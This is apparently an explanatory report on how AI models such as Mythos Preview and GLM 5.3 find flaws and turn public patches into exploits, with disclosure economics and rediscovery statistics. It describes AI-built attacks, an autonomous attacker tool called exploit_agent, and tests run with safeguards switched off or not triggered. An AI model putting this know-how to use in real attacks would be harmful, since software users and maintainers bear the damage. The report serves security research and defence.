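The Last Ones is the only test in the table that covers part of O. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it to imitate an intrusion into a company, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. But the simulated company had no staff or software defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore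 concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. The test also did not cover extracting a ransom and getting away with it.

F is harder to measure. The closest thing to a test is Anthropic's own exercise on about a thousand open-source projects, where the model must find a flaw unaided and cause the most severe crash it can. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third of five severity levels. The exercise measures finding and exploiting together, so we can't tell from it which of the two improved.

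Other evidence suggests that AI had already made flaws easier to find before Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, who said that AI-written reports had suddenly gone from obvious rubbish to real flaws. Those reports came from tools people already had. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain. The firms with early access found many more flaws than before, but they also had up to $100 million of free usage.

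Scores kept rising after April. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. The benchmark gives credit only for completing a simulated operation. By October Anthropic was offering approved security professionals even newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the June scores probably understate what the best models could do by the end of the year.

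### Beginners and experts

People with no security training gain the most compared with what they could do before, because they could not build exploits at all. Some of Anthropic's engineers, none with formal security training, asked Mythos Preview one evening to find flaws that would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. By the next morning they had a complete, working exploit. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models this capable would be widely available within six to twelve months, and that building exploits would then take far less expertise.

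Experts probably gain more in total because they already know how to carry out the rest of an attack. They also get more reliable exploits, which matter a great deal to an attacker who may get only one try. The published exploits for one old Chrome flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, a co-creator of ExploitBench, had once discussed Mythos Preview's approach with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

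Organised groups can also use AI to do work they would not otherwise have enough people to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks a collection of exploits that large would be impractical to build without AI.

A beginner with a perfect exploit still faces O, which includes getting the money out and staying out of prison. This should keep many beginners from making a living from attacks. But the condition G > F + E + O applies to people who want a profit, and somebody who only wants to cause damage can avoid much of O. WannaCry did its damage even though its developers had botched the ransom payments. Most of the additional crime will therefore probably come from groups that already run attacks, with a smaller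 and much less predictable share from people who previously could not have attacked anyone.

### Cheaper ways in

Pesoli and colleagues accept that the new models matter, but reject the idea that attacks will multiply as fast as flaws become cheap to find. Attackers take the cheapest dependable route to what they want, which can be buying a stolen password, tricking an employee or bribing an insider. If A is the cost of getting in that way, and the rest of the operation costs the same, a zero-day is worth developing only when F + E < A. An attacker who can buy a password for $500 would still do so if the price of a zero-day fell from $1 million to $100,000.

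Records of real break-ins give this some support. In its 2025 report, Verizon traced 20% of breaches to exploited flaws, 22% to misused credentials such as passwords, and 16% to phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone with a false message. Many of the exploited flaws already had patches, so zero-days account for only part of that 20%. Pesoli and colleagues add that the crude exploits in Anthropic's tests differ from the dependable, hard-to-detect exploit chains that brokers buy for millions.

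The argument is reasonable, but it is weaker against the results that came after the early Firefox test. The exploits that Mythos Preview built on ExploitBench had to work repeatedly and get past a real defence, so they are closer to what brokers sell. Exploitation is also a common way in. The security firm Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, found that exploitation was behind 33% of those whose cause it could identify, twice the share for stolen credentials. Good password protection also raises A, which makes a cheap zero-day attractive against the targets that used to be safest.

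O may be falling as well. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* describes how the criminal group TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. AI therefore makes the alternatives to zero-days easier too, so crime could grow without any rise in the use of zero-days. In November, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that attackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions.

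Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so an attacker who exploits one can steal money directly. Cheng and colleagues had models attack simulated copies of 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. A real thief would still have to launder the money, but wouldn't need to deceive employees or negotiate a ransom.

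### The exploit that Google found

On 11 May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had worked together on a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the login step that requires a second proof of identity after the password. The script worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web, and the groups planned to use it on a large scale. Google warned the vendor, which released a patch. Google thought this may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes had probably also hindered them.

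Google Threat Intelligence Group expressed "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence is much stronger that it helped write the exploit. The script had tutorial-style explanatory notes, detailed help menus, textbook formatting and a severity score on the industry's standard scale that the model appears to have made up. Criminals have little reason to explain or score their own exploit, while language models habitually add this kind of material.

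Google based its confidence about the discovery on the same traces, but they show only how the script was written. The kind of flaw is consistent with discovery by a model. The tool's login code relied on a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Such a mistake causes no crash, so conventional scanners tend to miss it, while language models are good at noticing when code contradicts its evident purpose. But people also find flaws like this by reading the code. One of the criminals could have spotted it and then asked a model to write the script, with the same traces in the result.

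Outsiders cannot easily check Google's judgement because it did not name the groups or the tool. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) was right to say only that this "may be the first known case", while SiliconANGLE called it confirmed. CyberScoop reported that Google was confident the criminals had used neither its own Gemini nor Mythos, the model Anthropic was holding back.

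The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password, as Unmitigated Risk's *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* also notes. This complicates Pesoli and colleagues' point about cheaper ways to break in. Here the zero-day made stolen passwords more valuable rather than competing with them, because it removed the protection that often makes a stolen password useless.

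Google recognised this exploit as AI-built because its developers had left the model's notes in the code. Anyone who deletes such notes leaves much less evidence. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks there are probably many more AI-built zero-days for every one that Google can trace. He may well be right, but we can't estimate their number from a method that detects only careless attackers.

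## How often two parties find the same flaw

Attackers and defenders now search the same software with similar models, so anyone who finds a flaw has more reason to ask whether others will find it too. Security researchers call it rediscovery, or a collision, when a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows about. The value of secrecy depends on how often this happens. Pixmill's maintainers knew about their flaw for 47 days before they published the fix. If nobody else would have found it in that time, publishing the details early would only have endangered users. But silence would have protected nobody if criminals had found the flaw in the second week, and it would have kept users from protecting themselves.

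### The case for saying nothing

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes people safer, which both sides in the dispute over disclosure had assumed. He compared the harm from a flaw that a defender finds first with the harm from one that an attacker finds first.

If a defender finds the flaw first, the vendor announces it and releases a patch at the same time. The announcement tells attackers about the flaw, and they attack users who have not installed the patch, causing damage C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, a small group exploits it in secret for a while and does additional damage, C_priv. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor releases a patch, and the public attacks follow. The total damage is then C_priv + C_pub.

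Now suppose a defender has found a flaw and can either report it or say nothing. Let p be the probability that an attacker later finds the same flaw. The costs are:

| | No attacker finds it | An attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | C_pub | C_pub |
| Say nothing | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

Reporting reduces the expected damage only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, or p > C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub)

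If public attacks would do $8 million of damage and secret ones $2 million, p has to be above 80%. The threshold is this high because users install patches slowly, which makes C_pub large. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would reduce C_pub and make reporting more attractive. Services such as Windows Autopatch have since automated patching for many office computers, but not for machines like the hospital scanner.

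Rescorla also thought that the damage from secret exploitation (C_priv) was fairly small, because somebody would notice if attackers used a secret flaw widely. He cited an estimate that such flaws leak after about a month. That was probably too optimistic, since Bilge and Dumitras later found secret attacks that had lasted as long as 30 months. He was closer to right about scale, since most of those attacks had reached very few machines. But attackers tend to save zero-days for valuable targets, so attacks on a few victims can still do a lot of damage.

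### Whether flaws run out

The probability that two parties find the same flaw depends partly on how many flaws a program contains. If the number is practically endless and people find flaws at random, two searchers will rarely find the same one, and fixing one will leave attackers with almost as many as before. If there are only a few, searchers will often find the same ones, and each fix will make it harder for attackers to find another.

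Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in a public database of flaws. He chose one version of each of four operating systems and counted the flaws that people found in each quarter after its release. None showed a statistically significant decline. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He also analysed all 1,391 flaws together, although he knew this would exaggerate any depletion. Even then, it took about two and a half years for people to find half of them.

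With a half-life of 2.5 years, people find about 24% of the remaining flaws each year and, over a long enough period, nearly all of them. For this case, Rescorla also argued that future damage counts for less than damage now. If society discounts future damage by 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only when an attacker's discovery does at least 12% more damage than a defender's. At a 12% discount rate, it has to do about 52% more. In the example above it does 25% more, so reporting is worthwhile at the 3% rate but not at the 12% rate. Rescorla's strongest conclusion, that disclosure always does harm, holds only if finding flaws does not deplete the supply at all, which his data neither ruled out nor established.

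In June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he found. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* answered Rescorla a year later with a smaller but cleaner data set. Ozment used the OpenBSD project's archive to trace each flaw in version 2.2 to the day someone wrote the faulty code. People had found 39 flaws in that version in 30 months. He tried ten statistical models of the monthly counts, and two fitted acceptably. In both, the number of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, with an estimated 4 left in one and 11 in the other. He did not call this conclusive, because a model in which the number did not shrink might also have fitted.

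*Milk or Wine*, by Ozment and Schechter, extended the work to 7.5 years and fifteen versions of OpenBSD. It found strong statistical evidence that people reported flaws in the old code less often over time, although the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable.

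This is reasonable evidence against an endless supply of flaws, but OpenBSD is a favourable case, which Ozment chose because its developers look for them unusually hard. He also had no measure of how many people were searching, so some of the decline could reflect a loss of interest.

The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD raises a further doubt, because almost all the searching that these studies covered had missed it. The studies probably measured how fast people were depleting the flaws they could find with the methods of the time. When a better method makes new flaws findable, depletion has to start again.

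Ozment also counted collisions directly in Microsoft's security bulletins, which credited outside finders with 182 flaws between 2002 and 2004. For 14 of them, or 7.7%, at least two people had found the flaw independently. The rate over a full year was presumably higher, because a second finder could get credit only while Microsoft was still working on the patch, which usually took less than three months.

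The first likely reason Ozment lists for collisions is that people use similar tools. Another is that searchers follow each other to new kinds of target. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries, the same kind of software as Pixmill. Anyone keeping a flaw in such a library secret at that time would have run a high risk of someone else finding it.

### Two estimates from 2017

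Two larger studies appeared in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used a private stock of exploits to which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had obtained rare access. The stock's owner, identified only by the pseudonym BUSBY, supplied information on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. Others had done so for 5.76% of the stock in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

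Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used vendors' records instead. They counted how many serious flaws had reports from two or more independent parties, usually before a patch came out:

| Software | Serious flaws | With more than one finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
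| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a revision in October 2017. The first version, in July, put the rate at roughly 15 to 20%. Herr and colleagues then discovered that some duplicates in Chrome's database were not collisions, because Google's automatic testing system or a single person had reported the same flaw twice. They also withdrew July's rough estimate that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of zero-days detected in use each year.

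The figure for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, is almost certainly too low. Two parties independently found its best-known flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them.

The two studies reached different figures partly because they counted different events. RAND counted a flaw only if the second finder made it public. If an intelligence agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, RAND would not have counted it, although that is the collision a government should worry about. Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the vendor, including one from the vendor's own staff or testing tools.

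The two studies also examined different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's staff had selected theirs for use in working exploits, and about 60% were in closed-source software. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and public researchers look for different flaws and use different methods. Fuzzing, a common method that involves feeding a program junk data until it crashes, tends to find different flaws than reading code does. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and many people were competing for rewards.

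RAND's data also support a higher rate than 5.7%. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before someone else finds and discloses its flaw. If this happens at a constant rate, as they assumed for that estimate, others find and disclose between 13% and 14% of the flaws each year, which is close to the overall figure from Herr and colleagues. The two RAND calculations need not agree exactly, because the survival estimate covers only 127 exploits and the 5.7% is a median. Still, 5.7% looks like the low end of what RAND found.

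An agency deciding whether to keep secret a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue would learn more from BUSBY's stock of exploits than from the duplicate reports. The duplicate reports are more useful to Pixmill's researcher, who has found a flaw in open-source code by feeding it a malformed picture. Neither study measured Rescorla's p, the chance that an attacker in particular finds the flaw.

### A thousand secret flaws

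Suppose a company holds 1,000 secret flaws, and each has the same constant chance r of rediscovery per year. The number that somebody else can be expected to find within d days is

1,000 × [1 − (1 − r)^(d/365)]

| Yearly rate | Found in 30 days | Found in 90 days | Time until 80% are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 5 | 14 | 27 years |
| 20% (close to Android) | 18 | 54 | 7 years |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 124 | 328 | 1 year |

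The 80% rate is not a measurement. It shows what a very large increase would do.

The last column connects these rates to Rescorla's argument. In the example where public attacks cost $8 million and secret ones $2 million, reporting was worthwhile only if p was above 80%. If every rediscoverer is an attacker, as Rescorla assumed, and discounting is ignored, p takes 27 years to reach 80% at a rate of 5.7% a year. Few programs stay in use that long, so the argument for not reporting holds. At 20% a year it depends on how long people keep using the software, and at 80% it fails within a year.

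According to the table, cutting the period of secrecy from 90 days to 30 prevents 9 rediscoveries per thousand flaws at the RAND rate and 204 at the hypothetical rate of 80% a year. But even at the higher rate, nobody else has found 876 of the 1,000 flaws by day 30. If the company publishes them all that day without patches ready, it tells attackers about 876 flaws they probably did not know about. A higher rediscovery rate is therefore a strong reason to patch faster, but a much weaker reason to publish without a patch.

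The rate at which a second party finds the same flaw is not constant over time. In Chrome, 6.9% of the flaws had a second finder within a month, whereas a constant rate of 10.8% a year would give 0.9%. In Android, the figure was 13.9%, compared with 2% at a constant rate. In RAND's stock of flaws, the share with a second finder in the median 90-day period was slightly lower than a constant rate would give, at about 0.9% instead of 1.4%.

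Some of the early bunching of rediscoveries is probably real, because a new tool or a newly popular target can lead several people to the same flaw at once. Some of it arises because hardly anyone reports a flaw again after a patch is out, so later rediscoveries go unrecorded. For flaws in popular open-source software, though, the table most likely understates the risk in the first month.

### Why AI should raise the rate

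AI can increase rediscovery because more searches of the same code give each flaw more chances to be found. The searches may also be more alike, since thousands of people now use the same few models. Ozment put similar tools first among the causes of collisions, and Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that even deeply buried flaws could have a high collision rate if several researchers used the same techniques.

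Two people using the same model will not necessarily get the same results, however, as Mythos Preview's thousand runs on OpenBSD showed. Someone who pays for ten runs could easily miss a flaw that someone else finds in a thousand. The extra collisions should therefore be most common among flaws that a model finds on almost every attempt, and among searchers who can afford many attempts.

Two organisations that find many flaws say that the risk of two parties finding the same one has risen. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), dated 16 November, reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve and gives this as a reason for shortening the company's disclosure deadlines. Three days earlier, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google's Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, said that language models had increased the risk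 that several parties, including malicious ones, discover the same bug. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

Neither organisation gave a rediscovery rate. Both are well placed to notice collisions, because maintainers can tell them when a reported flaw is already known. But Project Zero's jump in output shows only that it finds more flaws, and if enough flaws exist, several teams could each find more without overlapping much. Both organisations were also explaining policy changes that a higher rate would justify. Their statements make an increase likely, but do not show whether the yearly rate is now 25% or 80%, and the results in the table above differ greatly between those two rates.

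Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported. Garrity examined it for the security company VulnCheck in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* and found several entries where a patch appeared to be older than Anthropic's report. Somebody else may have found those flaws first, or the maintainers may have found them on their own. Developers may also have removed them unknowingly while rewriting code, which the RAND study found sometimes happens. In one clearer case, a company called AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

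That collision was between two defenders, and in Rescorla's terms it did no harm. It shows that different teams can find the same flaws, but not how often those teams include criminals. Garrity expects other researchers to find many of the flaws that Anthropic has not had time to report, and worries that attackers will find some of them first. This is plausible, particularly as models with similar abilities become easier to obtain.

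### When a rumour is enough

All these estimates assume that the second finder starts with no information. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that his AI agents could find an unpatched flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He could have exploited it well before the public patch was available.

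Even a vague hint can defeat secrecy as independent rediscovery does, because it greatly reduces the amount of code to search. An agent told that Pixmill has a memory flaw in how it reads image headers can ignore most of the library and concentrate on a few hundred lines. The kind of bare announcement that vendors once dismissed as theoretical might now be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

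Madhavapeddy's account is a single case, and an expert software maintainer may recognise a useful hint that most criminals would miss. Even so, the problem he describes gets worse as more people learn of a flaw. Before a patch for Pixmill comes out, its maintainers might want to warn the developers of the messaging app, the office suite and the hospital scanner. Someone on any of those teams could let slip to colleagues, in a chat channel or in public code that an image library is about to get an urgent fix. According to Willison's summary, Madhavapeddy argues that open-source projects cannot easily continue to embargo new flaws when agents find them this fast.

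## From a private report to an installed fix

The sooner somebody else is likely to find a flaw, the faster defenders have to fix it. Yet the hospital scanner in the Pixmill example didn't get its patch until November, more than six months after the volunteers published it. AI models have made finding flaws much faster, but most of the later steps still depend on people, who face a growing backlog of AI-found flaws.

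### Where flaws wait

After someone finds a flaw, people have to check that it is real and serious, report it to the maintainers, write a patch, test that the patch works without breaking anything else, release it, and install it on every affected machine. Users stay exposed until the patch is installed.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows the flaws its models find in open-source software through most of this process. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, clears up a confusing word in it: the "disclosed" flaws are those that maintainers have heard about privately, not those that the public knows about. These are the counts at two dates:

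| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Most candidates are still waiting for triage. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw a model has found, before anyone has checked it. Six security firms working for Anthropic try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 17% of the candidates. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the pace of the whole process.

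The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed. That share may not hold for the remaining candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. The 94% also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The models' severity ratings are less reliable. In May, Anthropic gave results for 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 91% of them as real, but only 62% as high or critical.

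Confirmed flaws then wait to be reported, and until they are, the people who could fix them do not know about them. By November the firms had confirmed 4,147 more flaws than they had reported. Some of those are duplicates, and Anthropic may have reported others directly, but it acknowledges that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to pass on. If 4,000 flaws wait for 90 days, other people will find about 57 of them at RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, or about 214 at 20% a year.

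The total number of reports is much larger than the number reviewed because Anthropic also sends findings straight to maintainers, some of whom ask for them unchecked. By November, 63% of all reports had gone this way. Maintainers then have to do the triage themselves, and some of these reports may be false alarms.

### How to read the 12%

By 2 November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, up from 6% in May. Anthropic said in May that the number was low because most of its reports were recent, it was probably undercounting patches, and it was adding work for maintainers who already had too much.

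The first reason has weakened since then. Every report in the May total was at least 164 days old by 2 November, well past the usual 90-day deadline. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 reports, 61% of those reports would still have no known patch.

Some of that 61% needs no patch. Unreviewed reports include false alarms, and maintainers decide not to fix some real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports were duplicates of the company's other findings, and that it stopped counting these duplicates in November. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself. The true share of flaws with a patch is therefore higher than 12%, though it is hard to say by how much.

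The ratio also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Maintainers short of time seem to have sensibly started with the worst flaws. If they have continued that way, they have removed more than 12% of the danger.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it sounds much better than the 12%. Between the two dates, the total number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. The number of reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

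A patched flaw may still endanger most of the software's users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed it, so it counts as patched. But every manufacturer that uses wolfSSL still has to build the new version into its products, and the owners have to install the update. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show whether users have installed the fixes.

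### The load on maintainers

Maintainers now get far more reports of real flaws than they used to. Each real flaw needs a fix, a test and a release, which take more of their time than recognizing and closing a false report.

Suppose Pixmill's volunteers have ten hours a week between them. Checking any report takes two hours, and fixing and testing a real flaw takes another ten. Anthropic's reports cover 680 projects and average between seven and eight flaws per project. Eight real flaws would take the volunteers 96 hours, or nearly ten weeks. Twenty worthless reports would add 40 hours and push the last fix to day 95, past a 90-day deadline. The shorter deadlines Anthropic announced in November would be even harder to meet.

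The figures behind the average vary widely. Thirteen of the CVE records on the dashboard are for wolfSSL alone. The dashboard also lists several image libraries much like Pixmill, including ImageMagick, libvips and OpenEXR.

According to Anthropic, several maintainers said in May that they were badly short of time, and some asked for slower reporting so that they could design patches. The request is reasonable, but it means that some flaws wait at Anthropic instead of with the maintainers, who cannot put the most urgent flaw first if they don't know about it.

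A finder who supplies a good patch with the report can save much of this work. If patches cut the time to fix and test each flaw from ten hours to four, Pixmill's volunteers finish all 28 reports by day 62 instead of day 95. They still have to check each patch, because it can be incomplete, as the RoguePlanet fix reportedly was, or break programs that depend on the library.

The best results so far come from organisations with paid staff. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes along with the 81 flaws, and that Mozilla had begun distributing updates by 7 November. In May, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, or 30 times the rate at which flaws Anthropic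 reported to open-source projects were patched.

The two rates cover different kinds of flaw, and the 2,100 may include many minor ones. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who does the fixing. A company can change its own code as soon as it likes, while an open-source fix usually has to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This suggests that writing the patch is often not the slow part. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process and sort reports. That help is closer to what Pixmill's volunteers would need, but the number of unpatched flaws on the dashboard has kept growing.

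### A patch points to the flaw

A patch protects the people who install it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw. Once Pixmill's patch was public, patch diffing narrowed their search from the whole library to the few lines that had changed.

Open-source projects can make security fixes less obvious. Mozilla publishes its fixes in Firefox's source code before the release that contains them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also restricts access to the original bug report. This may hide the fixes from a person skimming hundreds of changes, but a model can examine all of them.

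Firefox users are therefore exposed even before the patch gap begins, because they have no update to install until the release. Microsoft normally publishes the fix and the update for Windows together, so Windows users are exposed only during the patch gap.

Attackers used to need time to turn a patch into an exploit, and defenders relied on that time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. They then measured how much faster Anthropic's models could turn a patch into an exploit.

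For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues chose 18 security fixes in the browser's JavaScript engine. They gave each model the changed code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for each flaw, which would have been a strong hint. The models had no internet access. Each model first had to crash the old engine without crashing the new one, then build an exploit that read a secret file.

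For Windows, they used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Windows source code is secret, so the models worked from the compiled programs, automatic reconstructions of the code and Microsoft's short public notices. To succeed, an exploit had to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

| Test | Flaws | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
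|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crash | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Windows: full control | 21 | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The corrected version of Firefox would have come out 18 days after the first fix became public. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each. The model was also fairly consistent. When Xiao and colleagues gave it 50 attempts at each Firefox crash, it succeeded every time on 7 of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

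Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those 14 and gained full control with one from the "unlikely" group. Microsoft based these ratings on what human experts could do, and many companies install the most urgent patches first.

None of these exploits was a complete attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. The times are the best of three attempts. Xiao and colleagues also switched off the public models' safeguards, which an outside attacker would have to get around.

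Other tests used many more flaws. Anthropic's first test of this kind, two months earlier in April, used 100 Linux kernel flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and built 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater control of a machine, EconoTimes reported.

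### Firefox fixes that users could not yet install

Both companies can refuse a customer who wants to do this to real software, but once a model's parameters are public, nobody can refuse its users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes what Epoch AI did with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

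Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated attacker. It gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and all the information that was public on the day that version was released, and told the model to look for fixes that were in the source code but not yet in the released browser. The model then worked alone for up to 48 hours, choosing which flaws to use. Its task was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

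It succeeded against all six versions Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

This is a harder test than the one Xiao and colleagues ran on Firefox, because the exploit had to work against the whole browser and nobody told the model which change was a security fix. But the six successes are not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw that Mozilla had already fixed in its source code with an unpublished zero-day. Epoch AI reported the zero-day to Mozilla, which patched it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

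The $1,000 cost of an attack also excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of that work, but probably not all of it.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on them. Ament and colleagues are not very reassured, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But the failures suggest that a product's other defences still matter a good deal after a fix becomes public.

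They advise developers to keep fixes private until they can release them, to move fixes from test versions to users faster, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once when an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome already release updates every week. For a project like Pixmill, keeping a fix private means working outside the public source code that everyone else contributes to, which is awkward with two volunteers and gets harder as more join.

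### A tool that attackers were already using

In November Google reported that an attacker had automated the whole sequence. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a set of AI agents called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google had never before seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation with no person involved. Two months earlier, Google had said that it knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

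The same server held data from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear whether exploit_agent was responsible for most of the break-ins or very few, because the server also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites, and exploit_agent was labelled a "pilot" in a note in the configuration file.

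Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on n-days than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch limits the code the model has to examine. This fits the economics of attacks, since a patch removes most of the cost of finding the flaw (F) but not the cost of the exploit (E). But attackers still use zero-days. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, though a single month may be unusual.

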